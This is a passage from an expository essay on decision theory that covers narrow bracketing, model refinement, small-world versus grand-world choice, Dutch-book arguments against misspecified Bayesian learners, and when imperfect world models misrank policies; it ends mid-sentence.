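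If the agent is now offered $63.50 in place of B, it accepts. In a separate decision, it chooses D over a sure loss of $563.50. Together these choices give it a 25% chance of gaining $63.50 and a 75% chance of losing $936.50. The opposite choices would have given it a 25% chance of gaining $436.50 and a 75% chance of losing $563.50. It has given up $373, nearly all of the $375 difference between the two risk premiums.

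Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that this construction works very generally. If adding the same sum to every result of a gamble changes the agent's risk premium by more than some amount δ, there are two independent decisions, each with two options, in which a narrow bracketer picks a combination that is worse in distribution by δ. The proof requires that the agent can compare all gambles, prefers more money to less and has a certainty equivalent for every gamble, but not that it maximises expected utility. The agent can dislike risk at every level of wealth, as long as it dislikes the same risk more at one level than at another. Rabin and Weizsäcker also showed that an agent that gives nearly all the weight to its total winnings, and only a little to each gamble alone, can still choose a dominated combination.

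The exception is an agent whose risk premium never changes when the same sum is added to every result. Economists say that such an agent has constant absolute risk aversion. If it maximises expected utility and dislikes risk, its utility for x dollars can be written as −e^(−rx), where a larger r means a stronger dislike. Suppose it faces two independent gambles, X and Y. Then

E[−e^(−r(X+Y))] = −E[e^(−rX)] × E[e^(−rY)].

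The agent's choice of Y multiplies the value of every option for X by the same positive number, so it never changes which option for X is best. Choosing separately therefore gives the same result as choosing jointly. The same is true of a risk-neutral agent, which maximises its average winnings. But Rabin and Weizsäcker report that economists widely agree that constant risk aversion is not the best description of people, who usually seem to mind a given risk less as they get richer.

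If the gambles are correlated, even constant risk aversion does not protect a narrow bracketer. Suppose an agent with r = 0.008 holds one ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $100 if it lands tails. The agent values each ticket on its own at about $40, so it will sell each for $41. Together the tickets were certain to pay $100, so the agent loses $18 however the coin lands. *Too risky to hedge* (Zheng and Zhou, 2025) describes the corresponding mistake in investment, where narrow bracketers overlook risks they already carry and neglect chances to offset them. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that only risk-neutral agents can safely choose separately among correlated gambles.

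An agent might also combine some of its gambles but not all. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, consider an agent that sorts its sources of income into groups, finds the certainty equivalent of the total in each group, and adds these up. They prove that if the sources may be correlated, the agent avoids every dominated combination only if its choices maximise the expected utility of its total income. If the sources are independent, the agent can avoid dominated combinations and still keep its groups, as long as its risk aversion is constant and the same in each. Larger groups protect the agent from more dominated combinations, but only from those that fall entirely within one group.

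Within Ke and Zhang's model, then, avoiding every loss of this kind requires a single utility function. But that function depends only on total income, so it doesn't determine how the agent would trade income against anything else.

The argument does not depend on money. Fallucchi and Kaufmann, in *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers*, prove that separate and joint choices can be distinguished exactly when the person would pay more for some bundle of goods in one choice than in another. Someone else can then profit by selling the bundle to a narrow bracketer in the first choice and buying it back in the second.

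### How often people choose this way

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the original experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. Each person faced one version of the problem. The basic version used real money, with £2.40, £10 and £7.50 in place of $240, $1,000 and $750, and separate coin tosses settled the gambles.

| Version | People | Share choosing A and D |
|---|---|---|
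| Small sums, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Small sums, imaginary money | 44 | 34% |
| Sums 100 times larger, imaginary money | 48 | 54% |
| Small sums, real money, totals shown for all four pairs | 45 | 0% |

They also surveyed a representative sample of Americans about imaginary gambles. With the original dollar amounts, 66% of those who saw two separate decisions chose A and D, compared with 6% of those who saw the four combined gambles.

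Narrow bracketing explains another of their examples less well. In the first decision, people could accept or refuse an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600. In the second, they chose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and taking the second costs $50 on average compared with the reverse. When the decisions appeared separately, 53% made this pair of choices, but so did 38% of a group that saw the totals. Narrow bracketing cannot explain the 38%, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for it.

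They estimated that people made 89% of the survey decisions with narrow brackets. The figure depends on a statistical model in which everyone has the same utility function. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) points out that the designs of both experiments can rule out broad bracketing but not narrow bracketing, because with only two options in each decision, some utility function applied to each decision alone will fit any of the four possible pairs of choices.

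A comparison between two groups in the survey needs fewer assumptions. Both groups faced the same 16 combinations of options, but the survey divided those combinations into decisions differently for each group. Broad bracketers would choose the same combination either way. Rabin and Weizsäcker calculated that broad bracketers who prefer more money to less could account for at most 33% of the choices, even if each had a different attitude to risk.

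Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, found the same habit in decisions about work. They paid online workers to decode sequences of letters. One group chose between totals, such as 15 sequences for $6 or 30 sequences for $7. Another group had 15 required sequences and a $2 payment, and chose between no extra sequences for an extra $4 and 15 extra sequences for an extra $5. The totals were identical, but in one comparison the first group wanted an average of $2.88 to do the additional 15 sequences and the second wanted $2.07. A third group, which had no required sequences, wanted $2.31. The second group apparently took little account of the work it already had to do.

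### What an agent must know to add its gambles

One might reply that a capable agent would add its gambles together. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people would need a computer to do this for a realistic problem, such as choosing a portfolio, and an AI system would have less trouble with the arithmetic. But arithmetic does not seem to be what stopped the people in these experiments. The online workers needed only to add 15 to 15 and one sum of money to another. In the American survey, people who answered three mathematical questions correctly were not significantly less likely to choose dominated pairs.

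To combine two gambles, an agent must know that both exist, that their results go into the same total, how the draws are related and how much it values each possible total. The students had all the facts about the gambles on one page. An agent that receives its choices one at a time doesn't know what it will be offered next week, and a trading program that handles two orders without a shared record may not have access to the offer it received a minute ago. Even if the agent has a complete list, 20 decisions with two options each allow 1,048,576 combinations. A computer can search that many, but the number doubles with each further decision. An agent that planned for every choice it might ever face would be making a single decision about how to live, as in Savage's grand world.

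An agent doesn't always need the list. A risk-neutral agent loses nothing by judging each money gamble alone, whether or not the gambles are correlated. Another agent could assume that it will face many more gambles like the present one, without knowing what they are. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma argues that this assumption pushes even agents who reject expected utility towards behaving as though they accepted it.

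Thoma starts from a story told by the economist Paul Samuelson. A colleague refused a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The series has an average gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of losing money. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser cannot have these preferences if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the series.

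The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory that allows them. An agent values a gamble by starting with the value of the worst result and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the probability, and each dollar is worth the same to the agent. One bet is then worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −$25, so the agent refuses it. Two bets together are worth −$12.50 and three are worth about $9, so it accepts three or more. A hundred are worth about $4,005. As the number of bets grows, the value per bet approaches its average gain of $50, the value an expected-utility maximiser with the same utility for money would give it.

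Real agents face small risks all the time, such as an unreliable train or an untried restaurant. Thoma adopts the philosopher James Joyce's principle that a choice in a small world is rational only if the agent has reason to think it would choose the same way in the grand world. An agent that follows this principle, plans its whole series of choices and keeps to the plan will accept nearly all small bets that increase its utility on average. When the bets differ in kind, Thoma presents this conclusion as a plausible extrapolation from the case of repeated bets. The conclusion also covers only small stakes, so it may not hold for a rare, high-stakes gamble.

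The agent could instead decide afresh each day. If it knows there will be exactly a hundred bets, it foresees that it will refuse the last one, so it treats the ninety-ninth as the last and refuses that too, and so on back to the first. At the outset, it would pay up to about $4,005 for a binding commitment to accept them all, and would then be worse off than if it had accepted them without paying. But Thoma points out that it can avoid this sure loss by not buying the commitment and refusing every bet. That choice is not dominated, since the series might lose money. In this case, the pressure towards expected utility comes from the large gain the agent would probably miss, rather than from a certain loss.

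A defender of Buchak's theory could also say that agents may rationally group their choices however they like. Thoma replies that the theory would then permit almost any pattern of accepting and refusing bets, and would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk. Knowing an agent's utilities and how it weights probabilities would not be enough to predict whether it would take Samuelson's bet, because that would also depend on how many bets it was considering together.

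## A model refined between two trades

An agent can also lose money by changing its model between choices. Suppose it values staying at home at 50 and a job abroad at 60, and switching between them costs 1. It pays 1 to take the job. Then it considers the job more closely and realises that it may not get a visa. The job is worth 70 with a visa and 10 without one, and the two seem equally likely, so the agent now values the job at ½ × 70 + ½ × 10 = 40. It pays another 1 to stay at home.

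In the first model, switching was worth 59 and staying was worth 50. In the second, switching back was worth 49 and staying was worth 40. The agent maximised expected utility both times, but it is back where it began and 2 poorer, whether or not it would have got the visa. Yudkowsky's diner had circular preferences, so the waiter could have repeated the trick all evening. This agent now prefers home and will stay there unless something changes its mind again.

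### Exploitation or learning?

People often pay to do something and then pay to undo it without having made a mistake. Someone might buy a train ticket to a meeting, hear that the meeting is off, and pay a fee to return the ticket. The agent with the job offer received no such news and only thought harder. The standard theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes an agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. But an agent that hasn't done the thinking may be as unsure of what it will conclude as it would be of the contents of a letter from the consulate.

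Suppose that before the first trade, the agent expected that a closer look would lead it to value the job at either 80 or 40, with equal probability. Its value of 60 was then the average of the two. If it switches first and looks afterwards, it ends up with 79 half the time and 48 half the time, an average of 63.5. That is well above the 50 it would get by never moving, so the gamble is a good one even though it loses 2 in the bad case. The agent would do slightly better by looking before it pays, which gives an average of 64.5.

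The agent has less excuse if it could have predicted the direction of the change. Suppose it knows from experience that its first estimate for a job abroad always falls by 20 once it considers the details. Then its best estimate is already 40, and it should not pay to switch. A trader who knows nothing about visas could exploit this agent by selling it one job abroad after another and asking it each time to think carefully. To prevent this, the agent must value an option now at the average of the values it expects to reach on reflection. It can do this by correcting its estimates for jobs abroad, without working out how it would trade such jobs against everything else in its life.

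A trader who has read the visa rules can also make a sure 2 from an agent with no such bias. The trader sells it the job, mentions the visa, and then charges it to switch back. The agent couldn't have found the problem by checking its first model for consistency. The trader profits from knowing more, as an insider does on the stock market. If this happens often, though, the agent can learn to treat an eager seller as a sign of drawbacks it hasn't thought of, and lower its estimate of the offer's value in advance.

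It can do this without knowing what the drawbacks are. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, use a formal model in which an agent with limited awareness cannot know for certain that it has overlooked any possibility. But they add that the agent can infer from experience that its model is probably incomplete.

### When more detail changes nothing

More detail cannot cause a reversal if the coarse value already equals the average of the fine values, weighted by their probabilities. If an outcome c divides into finer outcomes cᵢ, the condition is

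U(c) = Σ P(cᵢ | c) × U(cᵢ).

An agent that met this condition would have valued the job at 40 from the start and stayed at home. It could add more detail without changing this value. Suppose it divides "visa granted" into a pleasant employer, worth 90, and an unpleasant one, worth 50, each equally likely. The job is then worth ¼ × 90 + ¼ × 50 + ½ × 10, which is still 40. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, call this property partition invariance. It lets an expected-utility maximiser get the same answer in a small world as in the grand world.

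Buchak's theory, described in the previous section, lacks this property. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to yield 0, 1 or 2. Under the rule that squares probabilities, it is worth (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If the agent merges the two worst results and values them together by the same rule, the merged result is worth 1/4, and the gamble is worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Given the choice between the gamble and a sure 1/2, the agent would take the gamble in the detailed model and the sure 1/2 in the coarse one. It might pay a small fee to switch each time it changed models, even though it knew all the probabilities and values from the start.

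Buchak responds by applying the theory only to outcomes that include everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg object that this undermines one of the theory's main attractions, that it permits people to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million a utility of 2 and nothing a utility of 0, then under the rule that squares probabilities the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.990. But someone who wins $1 million can still fall ill or lose everything in a lawsuit, so Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize's single utility with a bell curve of standard deviation 0.2. The gamble was then worth more, at 0.900 to 0.887. They could restore the original preference only with a much narrower curve or an implausibly extreme or specific attitude to risk.

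This argument for expected utility applies to an agent with many models. If the agent values each coarse outcome at the correct average of the detailed outcomes it covers, it can move between coarse and detailed models without reversing its choices. But to calculate those averages it needs the values of the detailed outcomes, and it used a coarse model to avoid working those out.

### Carl's choice

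Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, argues that further detail could undermine any model a person can grasp. In Kim's example, Carl has inherited enough money for a trip to the Maldives but not for an expedition to Everest. A friend offers him an investment that would pay for Everest if it succeeded and leave him with no trip if it failed. Kim gives no numbers, so suppose Carl values Everest at 100, the Maldives at 50 and no trip at 0, and thinks the investment has a 60% chance of success. He then prefers to invest.

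He then asks whether the stock market will rise. He thinks it has a 40% chance of rising, and that the investment has a 75% chance of succeeding if it does and a 25% chance if it doesn't. That makes the overall chance of success 45%, so he now prefers the Maldives. Or he might ask whether he would reach the summit. This depends on the weather, which is good half the time. He values reaching the summit at 110 and turning back at −10, because he would hate to fail. Everest is then worth 50 to him instead of 100.

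| What Carl considers | Value of investing | Value of the Maldives |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the investment succeeds | 60 | 50 |
| The stock market as well | 45 | 50 |
| The weather on Everest, but not the market | 30 | 50 |

In Kim's account, a model is weakly stable if adding detail never changes the agent's preferences among the model's acts. It is strongly stable if adding detail never changes the probabilities or utilities either, so that each utility in the coarse model is the weighted average of the corresponding utilities in the refined one. The firewood bets show the difference, because allowing for the weather's effect on the value of wood changed the probability of a cold day but none of the choices.

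According to Kim, three things make small models unstable. Some possibility outside the model may be correlated with one inside it, as the stock market was with the investment. A new detail may bring a neglected value to mind, such as Carl's dislike of failure. A new detail may also change how the agent weighs the values it already had, so that Carl begins to care more about success than adventure. Every model a person can grasp leaves something out, so Kim concludes that no such model is stable.

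Coherence does not determine how to repair the mismatch, either. Kim makes this point about probabilities, but it also applies to the job abroad. The agent can lower its value for the job from 60 to 40. It can also keep the 60 and change the value of the job with a visa to 110, or change the chance of a visa to 5/6. The axioms require only that the agent not leave all the numbers as they are.

Kim's argument relies on strong stability, but an agent can avoid paying twice with less. If a new detail changes Carl's estimate of the investment's chances from 60% to 58%, the model is unstable but Carl still invests. The agent with the job offer will not pay to go home unless the value it assigns to the job falls below 49. Small errors in a coarse model therefore do no harm when one option is clearly ahead. The danger arises when the options are close or the model leaves out something large.

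### Coherence within one frame

Kim concludes from this instability that rationality does not require an agent to have one probability function and one utility function for every decision it might face. As Kim argues in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, people cannot meet such a requirement, because they would need opinions about descriptions of the world too detailed to think about. Until a person has formed some judgement about two complete ways the world might be, neither counts as better by that person's standards. The difficulty is therefore not one of calculation, as it is in chess, where a best strategy exists but nobody can compute it.

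An agent also cannot build such judgements by adding up simpler ones. Someone who can rank jobs by salary, and separately by location, may still have no view about a well-paid job in a dull town.

In Kim's alternative, coherence applies only within a single decision, to the possibilities that the agent has marked as relevant. The agent marks them by adopting a goal and some assumptions about the evidence. Carl might decide that he wants adventure, by which he means an exotic place and a dangerous activity. He might also assume that the investment depends entirely on whether the price of oil doubles, and that the price is as likely to double as a fair coin is to land heads. Relative to that goal and those assumptions, no further detail can change his mind.

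This stipulates that a model is stable, but nothing in it stops Carl from adopting another goal tomorrow. If he pays to invest for the sake of adventure, then pays to withdraw because he wants a holiday that cannot fail, he is locally coherent both times, even though he has paid twice. Kim partly answers this with a harsher example. John must choose between two bets with the same average winnings, one of which guarantees him a flogging. If his only goal is money, he can coherently be indifferent between them. But he could also treat the choice of a goal as a decision, and then a goal that includes avoiding pain is at least as good whatever happens. In this case, the demand for consistency also applies to his choice of goal, though Kim doubts that a broader goal is always better.

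The prediction about AI depends more on whether an agent loses anything than on whether it deserves criticism. Carl may be blameless, but Omohundro's argument requires only a loss and a system able to notice and prevent it. Kim's argument also depends on what an agent can grasp, so a machine that could keep track of more detail than a person would have fewer excuses.

### Values made along with the model

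So far, the example has assumed that the agent had a value for the job before it considered the visa, and that this value was either right or wrong. There is evidence that people often have no such value. Kim describes an experiment by Fischer and colleagues in which students compared two jobs. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days' holiday, and Job B paid $36,500 with 5 days. When the students chose between the jobs directly, 75% preferred Job B. In another task, they named the salary at which a job with 5 days' holiday would be as good as Job A. Naming more than $36,500 implied that Job A was better than Job B, and by this measure only 25% preferred Job B.

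Researchers have found the same kind of reversal many times, including among gamblers in Las Vegas. One explanation is that people look for a difference between the options when choosing, so the most important feature dominates, but look for a balance when matching. A trader who knew this could let people choose Job B, ask them a matching question, and then offer to exchange Job B for Job A at a price. The students had all the facts about both jobs throughout, so the second question couldn't have taught them anything about the jobs.

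Findings of this kind led Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, to reinterpret Savage's theory. Shafer argued that people construct their probabilities and preferences, as well as the small worlds in which they make those judgements. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares a real decision with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good, but sometimes another argument is more convincing.

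If Shafer is right, the agent constructed the value of 60 when it framed the choice as home or abroad, and constructed a new value of 40 when it added the visa. The 60 was then not a poor measurement of a true value of 40, and calling the revision learning is misleading, at least if learning means getting closer to a fact. But the agent still loses 2, and it still has reason to correct its estimate if it can predict whether the next value it constructs will be higher or lower.

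### Rules for extending a model

An agent that uses many small models needs a way to extend a model that turns out to be too small and a way to keep related models consistent. Savage's theorem provides neither, because it describes an agent whose sets of possible states and consequences never change.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, extends the theorem to an agent whose lists of states and outcomes differ between contexts. The agent might overlook a possibility or treat several as one. Dietrich states six axioms modelled on Savage's and proves that an agent satisfies them exactly when it maximises expected utility in each context and revises its probabilities and utilities by three rules.

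The first rule allows the utilities of outcomes that appear in both contexts to change only in zero point and unit, which preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose the agent with the job offer also values studying at 40 and retiring at 20. After it splits the job in two, the gap between home and studying must still be half the gap between studying and retiring. The second rule requires the probabilities of events that appear in both contexts to change in proportion. If the agent thinks rain is twice as likely as snow, it must still think so after dividing dry weather into sunshine and fog. The third rule requires that enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have the same probabilities in every context.

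These rules do not prevent the loss of 2. They govern what the two models have in common, but the loss comes from an outcome that only one of the models splits up. Dietrich notes that reversals of this kind are consistent with all six axioms. The axioms even allow an agent to value the undivided job at 80, more than it would value the job with or without a visa.

To rule this out, Dietrich defines "classical" utilities, which make every coarse outcome worth the weighted average of its parts. But he also asks why an agent that could value outcomes by their finest details wouldn't already think in those details. One possible answer is that the agent can but usually finds it simpler not to, and considers them only when setting its values. Dietrich leaves open whether any real mind works that way.

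Grant and Quiggin ask when an agent can safely ignore what it hasn't thought of. They call an agent sequentially consistent if, once it becomes aware of more possibilities, it still regards its past decisions as the best it could have made before it received any later news. They prove that two conditions are enough. The possibilities it overlooked must be independent of those it considered, and its total utility must combine the utility of what it considered, u, with the utility of what it overlooked, v, as

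u + v + kuv,

where k is a constant and both 1 + ku and 1 + kv are always positive. If k is zero, the overlooked part simply adds to the total and cannot affect the choice, even without independence. Otherwise, one plus k times the total equals (1 + ku)(1 + kv), so the overlooked part rescales every option alike and the best option stays the best. Grant and Quiggin give the example of constant absolute risk aversion, which protected separate choices among independent gambles in the same way.

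Suppose the agent learns that an aunt may leave it a piano, worth 5 wherever it lives. If it gets the piano, home is worth 55 and the job 65, so its choice doesn't change. The visa fails the test because it affects the value of the job itself. Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". If they hold, telling the agent about further possibilities gives it more to think about without improving its decisions, but otherwise outside help may improve them. An adviser who knew about the visa would mention it before the first trade, while a trader would wait until afterwards.

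An agent could also repair its models piece by piece. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory suits this because it gives a value to any event, however coarse, and requires that value to be the average of the values of its parts. The agent can start by valuing the job at roughly 60, divide it into two parts, revise the value to 40, and divide it again only if the choice is close or the stakes are high. This fixes one mismatch at a time and can leave any number of others undiscovered. A rule against returning to an option it had paid to leave would also avoid the second fee, but the agent would be left with a job it values at 40.

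Some of the mismatches will not be worth finding. In the earlier case, a closer look would leave the job worth either 80 or 40. An agent that never looks expects 59 from moving, while one that looks first expects 64.5 minus the value it loses by looking. If that loss is more than 5.5, the agent does better by its own estimate to take the job without thinking about visas.

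## A coherent agent with a wrong model

The problems in the cases so far came from two models that disagreed, or from two decisions that an agent considered separately. An agent with one fixed model has no such mismatch, but it can still lose if the model is wrong. A bettor who values a $1 ticket on heads at 60 cents and a $1 ticket on tails at 40 cents is coherent, but if the coin is fair, it loses ten cents on average for every heads ticket it buys at 60 cents.

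That example works because everyone agrees on the true probability of heads. Often nobody knows the true probability of a state, such as a prize being behind the first of three doors, so nobody can call an agent's starting beliefs wrong. People may know much more about likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence given each state, such as how often a medical test is positive in people who have the disease. An agent can follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, and still reach bad conclusions because it has the likelihoods wrong.

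### Two theorems about learners

Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, asked what a bookmaker can take from a coherent agent with a wrong model. The agent makes a series of observations that bear on an unknown state. The bookmaker, who sees nothing the agent doesn't, prepares a bet on the state for each observation the agent might make. The agent accepts a bet if its current beliefs give the bet a positive expected payoff.

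Some sets of bets can cost an agent money and never bring it a net gain, whatever the state and whatever it observes. By one theorem, an agent is safe from all such sets if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The likelihoods it uses need not be correct, as long as its present belief is a weighted average of the beliefs it might hold after the next observation. The agent with the job offer had to meet a similar condition to avoid predictable changes of mind.

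The other theorem is about average losses. The bookmaker now looks for a set of bets that gives the agent an average payoff of zero or less in every state, and less than zero in at least one. The average is over the observations that each state really produces. An agent is safe from all such sets of bets if and only if its beliefs follow from a lexicographic prior by Bayes' rule with the correct likelihoods.

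A lexicographic prior is a ranked list of probability distributions, in which each state has a positive probability in exactly one. The agent uses the top distribution until it observes something that distribution rules out, then moves down to the next one that allows the observation. For example, someone who is certain that their keys are in the kitchen might have a second distribution that gives a 60% chance that they are in the car and a 40% chance that they are in the garden. If they learn that the keys are not in the kitchen, they can't update the first distribution by Bayes' rule, because that would require dividing zero by zero, so they use the second.

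### A game show with a hidden rule

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, which hides the car two times in three.

Catonini and Lanzani change the rules so that the host secretly draws a door at random, steps backwards from it through the cycle A, B, C, and opens the first door that hides a goat. If the car is behind B, for example, the host opens A after drawing B or C, and opens C after drawing A. The agent sees only which door the host opens.

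| Car is behind | Chance that A opens | Chance that B opens | Chance that C opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Suppose the agent ignores the procedure and treats the two closed doors as equally likely. If door A opens, the bookmaker offers a bet that wins $3 if the car is behind C and loses $2 if it is behind B. If B opens, the bet wins $3 on A and loses $2 on C. If C opens, it wins $3 on B and loses $2 on A. The agent values each bet at ½ × $3 − ½ × $2, or 50 cents, so it accepts.

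If the car is behind B, the agent loses $2 with probability 2/3 and wins $3 with probability 1/3, an average loss of 33 cents. The average is the same if the car is behind A or C, so the bookmaker expects to profit wherever the car is, without knowing its location.

The agent still wins one game in three, so this is not a sure loss. If it gave each door a probability of 1/3 at the start, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from it, because 1/3 is an average of the probabilities it may hold later. Suppose instead that it gave A a probability of 2/3 at the start, although it knew this would fall to 1/2 or less once a door had opened. A bookmaker could sell it a $1 ticket on A for 65 cents and buy the ticket back for 51 cents if B or C opened. The agent would lose 14 cents in that case, and 65 cents if A opened, because the ticket would then be worthless.

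The 33-cent loss arises instead because no starting probabilities, combined with the correct likelihoods, could produce the agent's beliefs. Door A opens twice as often when the car is behind B as when it is behind C. To end up with even odds after A opens, an agent with the correct likelihoods must have started out thinking B half as likely as C. By the same reasoning about the other doors, it must have thought C half as likely as A, and A half as likely as B. These three requirements cannot all hold, just as no scores could fit the diner's ranking of pizza toppings.

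But the circle exists only for someone who knows the host's procedure. The agent's likelihoods assume that the host opens either goat door equally often, and its beliefs follow from those likelihoods and an equal starting chance for each door. Even if it studied all three bets before the show, it would still expect to gain 50 cents wherever the car was. The bettor who paid 51 cents for each of two opposite tickets could have found the loss by adding up the prices, but this agent will find nothing by checking its beliefs for consistency. This matters for Omohundro's prediction that a self-inspecting machine would find and repair its vulnerabilities.

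An agent with correct likelihoods cannot accept a set of bets whose average result is zero or negative in every state. If the average result in each state is weighted by the agent's own starting probabilities, the total equals the payoff the agent expected, which is positive if it accepted any bets. An agent with odd starting beliefs may therefore lose heavily in some states, but it must gain on average in others. The lexicographic prior extends this argument to states that the agent at first thought impossible.

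Partial knowledge can increase an agent's losses. Catonini and Lanzani describe a second contestant who remembers the solution to the original problem. When A opens, this contestant correctly infers that the host probably drew B, and so gives C a probability of 2/3. That reasoning would be sound in a different game, but in this one B has the probability of 2/3. The contestant would accept a bet that wins $3 if the prize is behind C and loses almost $6 if it is behind B, and could lose almost $3 per game on average. The contestant who splits the odds evenly would risk almost $3 to win the same amount, and could lose almost $1 per game on average.

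### Beliefs made up after a surprise

An agent can also fail the stricter test because it has no starting beliefs. In Catonini and Lanzani's example, Larry takes the first bus that comes on New Year's Eve, hoping to see fireworks at the square, the marina or the park. Buses to the three places run in a fixed rotation. If Larry finds no fireworks where he gets off, he always gives a probability of 3/4 to the place served by the bus before his. A bookmaker offers him a bet that wins him $9 if the fireworks are there and loses him $10 if they are at the remaining place.

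Larry expects to gain $4.25, but he loses 33 cents on average. Wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to arrive at the right place and make no bet, to win $9, or to lose $10. Each of his three possible beliefs might be reasonable alone, and he would never hold two of them on the same night. The theorem still requires beliefs after different surprises to fit together, so an agent with a lexicographic prior has to fix its reserve distributions in advance.

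Both theorems assume that an agent gives no probability to a state that its observations have ruled out. Without this assumption, even an agent that follows Bayes' rule can suffer a sure loss. Suppose door A opens to show a goat, but the agent's model wrongly allows a 1% chance that the car is there anyway, perhaps because the goat might be a hologram. The agent will accept a bet that wins $1,000 if the car is behind A and loses $1 otherwise, and it will always lose the dollar. Its beliefs are consistent with its own model, so a sure loss, as judged by someone who knows which observations are possible, does not prove that the loser's beliefs conflict with each other.

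### What the bookmaker must know

The bookmaker in the game show needs to know roughly how the host behaves. At stakes of $3 against $2, the bets are profitable as long as the host opens the more likely goat door more than 60% of the time, whichever door hides the car. At $3 against $2.90, any rate above 51% is enough. At exactly 50%, the agent's model is correct and the bookmaker can no longer exploit it.

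Catonini and Lanzani prove a general version. If the ratios in a circle of n comparisons multiply to r instead of 1, some set of bets will work even if the bookmaker misjudges the relative likelihood of two observations by a factor approaching the nth root of 1/r. The circle of doors has three ratios of 1/2, which multiply to 1/8, so the bookmaker can be wrong by a factor of almost 2, the cube root of 8. A bookmaker can therefore profit with a wrong model, provided that the agent's model is worse.

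The bookmaker must also find out which bets the agent will accept. Catonini and Lanzani reply that trial and error may be enough, and that investors in a market may pick a losing combination of assets on their own.

Experience may not correct the mistake either. In their venture-capital example, a startup is either good or bad and faces a series of milestones. A good startup reaches the first with probability 2/3, and each later one with probability 3/4 after a success and 1/2 after a failure. A bad startup reaches the first with probability 1/3, and each later one with probability 1/2 after a success and 1/4 after a failure. The founders know that good firms reach two-thirds of their milestones and bad firms one-third, but they treat each firm's results as independent. They therefore read too much into runs of success or failure.

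Suppose the founders start out thinking their firm is equally likely to be good or bad. After four successes, they put the chance that it is good at 94%, when the correct figure is 87%. After a success, two failures and another success, they put it at 50%, when the correct figure is 57%. A good firm is worth 2/3 and a bad one 1/3. After the mixed record, the founders value the firm at 0.50, so they sell when an investor offers 0.51. After four successes, the investor offers a cheap loan that is worth 0.01 to the founders but costs them half the firm if the firm is bad, and they accept. Averaged over all possible records, good startups lose about 0.004 and bad ones about 0.001.

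The amounts are small, and each startup receives at most one of the offers, so the investor needs many startups to rely on the average. The founders have little reason to doubt their model, because over a long series of milestones they become certain of the right answer about their firm, and the share of successes matches their prediction. Catonini and Lanzani note that this model would survive by the standards of most research on how wrong models persist. The founders could discover the error by counting how often one success follows another, but the results they track would not prompt them to do so.

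The founders and the contestants already maximise expected money, so they don't need a new utility function. They lack an accurate model of how milestones or hosts behave.

### Planning inside an imperfect world model

Many AI systems choose actions by planning inside a world model, which is a learned prediction of how the environment responds to each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when such a model ranks policies correctly. Write J(π) for the value of policy π in the real environment and J′(π) for its value in the learned model. The paper calls the model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

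J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π).

In other words, the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The definition doesn't involve a bookmaker or a sure loss, and it doesn't require the agent to adopt either policy. An agent whose model misranks two mediocre policies may still choose the best one. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers say that a system exploits its model when it finds a policy that does well in simulation and badly in reality.

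An example from one of the paper's proofs shows how much value an agent can lose when its model swaps two options. A machine yields a reward of 1 per step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. It has a safe setting and a risky one, which has a 1% chance of breaking the machine at each step. The learned model has the settings the wrong way round, so each of its predictions about the next step is wrong by at most one percentage point. If each reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, the safe setting is worth 100 and the risky one about 50. An agent that maximises expected utility perfectly within this model will choose the risky setting and lose about half the value it could have had.

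In Savage's firewood bets, an agent can have distorted probabilities in a small world and still rank its options correctly. The paper proves that this is rare for world models if the set of policies is rich enough. If the set contains all non-stationary policies, meaning those that may act differently at different times, every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, with two trivial exceptions. Either the model ranks all policies correctly, or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality.

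The proof relies on blending policies. Suppose policies X and Y are both worth 10 in reality, but X is worth 10 and Y is worth 9 in the model. Ranking X above Y is harmless because they are actually tied. Now take a good policy worth 12 in reality and a bad one worth 4, both worth 10 in the model. Blend X with a 1% chance of following the bad policy, and Y with a 1% chance of following the good one. In reality the X blend is worth 9.94 and the Y blend 10.02, but in the model they are worth 10 and 9.01. The model now ranks the slightly worse blend higher.

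The same conclusion holds for policies that never change with time, and even for those that are close to the best available. The paper therefore asks when an agent can at least avoid large reversals, in which the model and reality disagree about two policies and each prefers its favourite by more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. The effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each reward relative to the one before. No reversal larger than ε is possible if this horizon is at most

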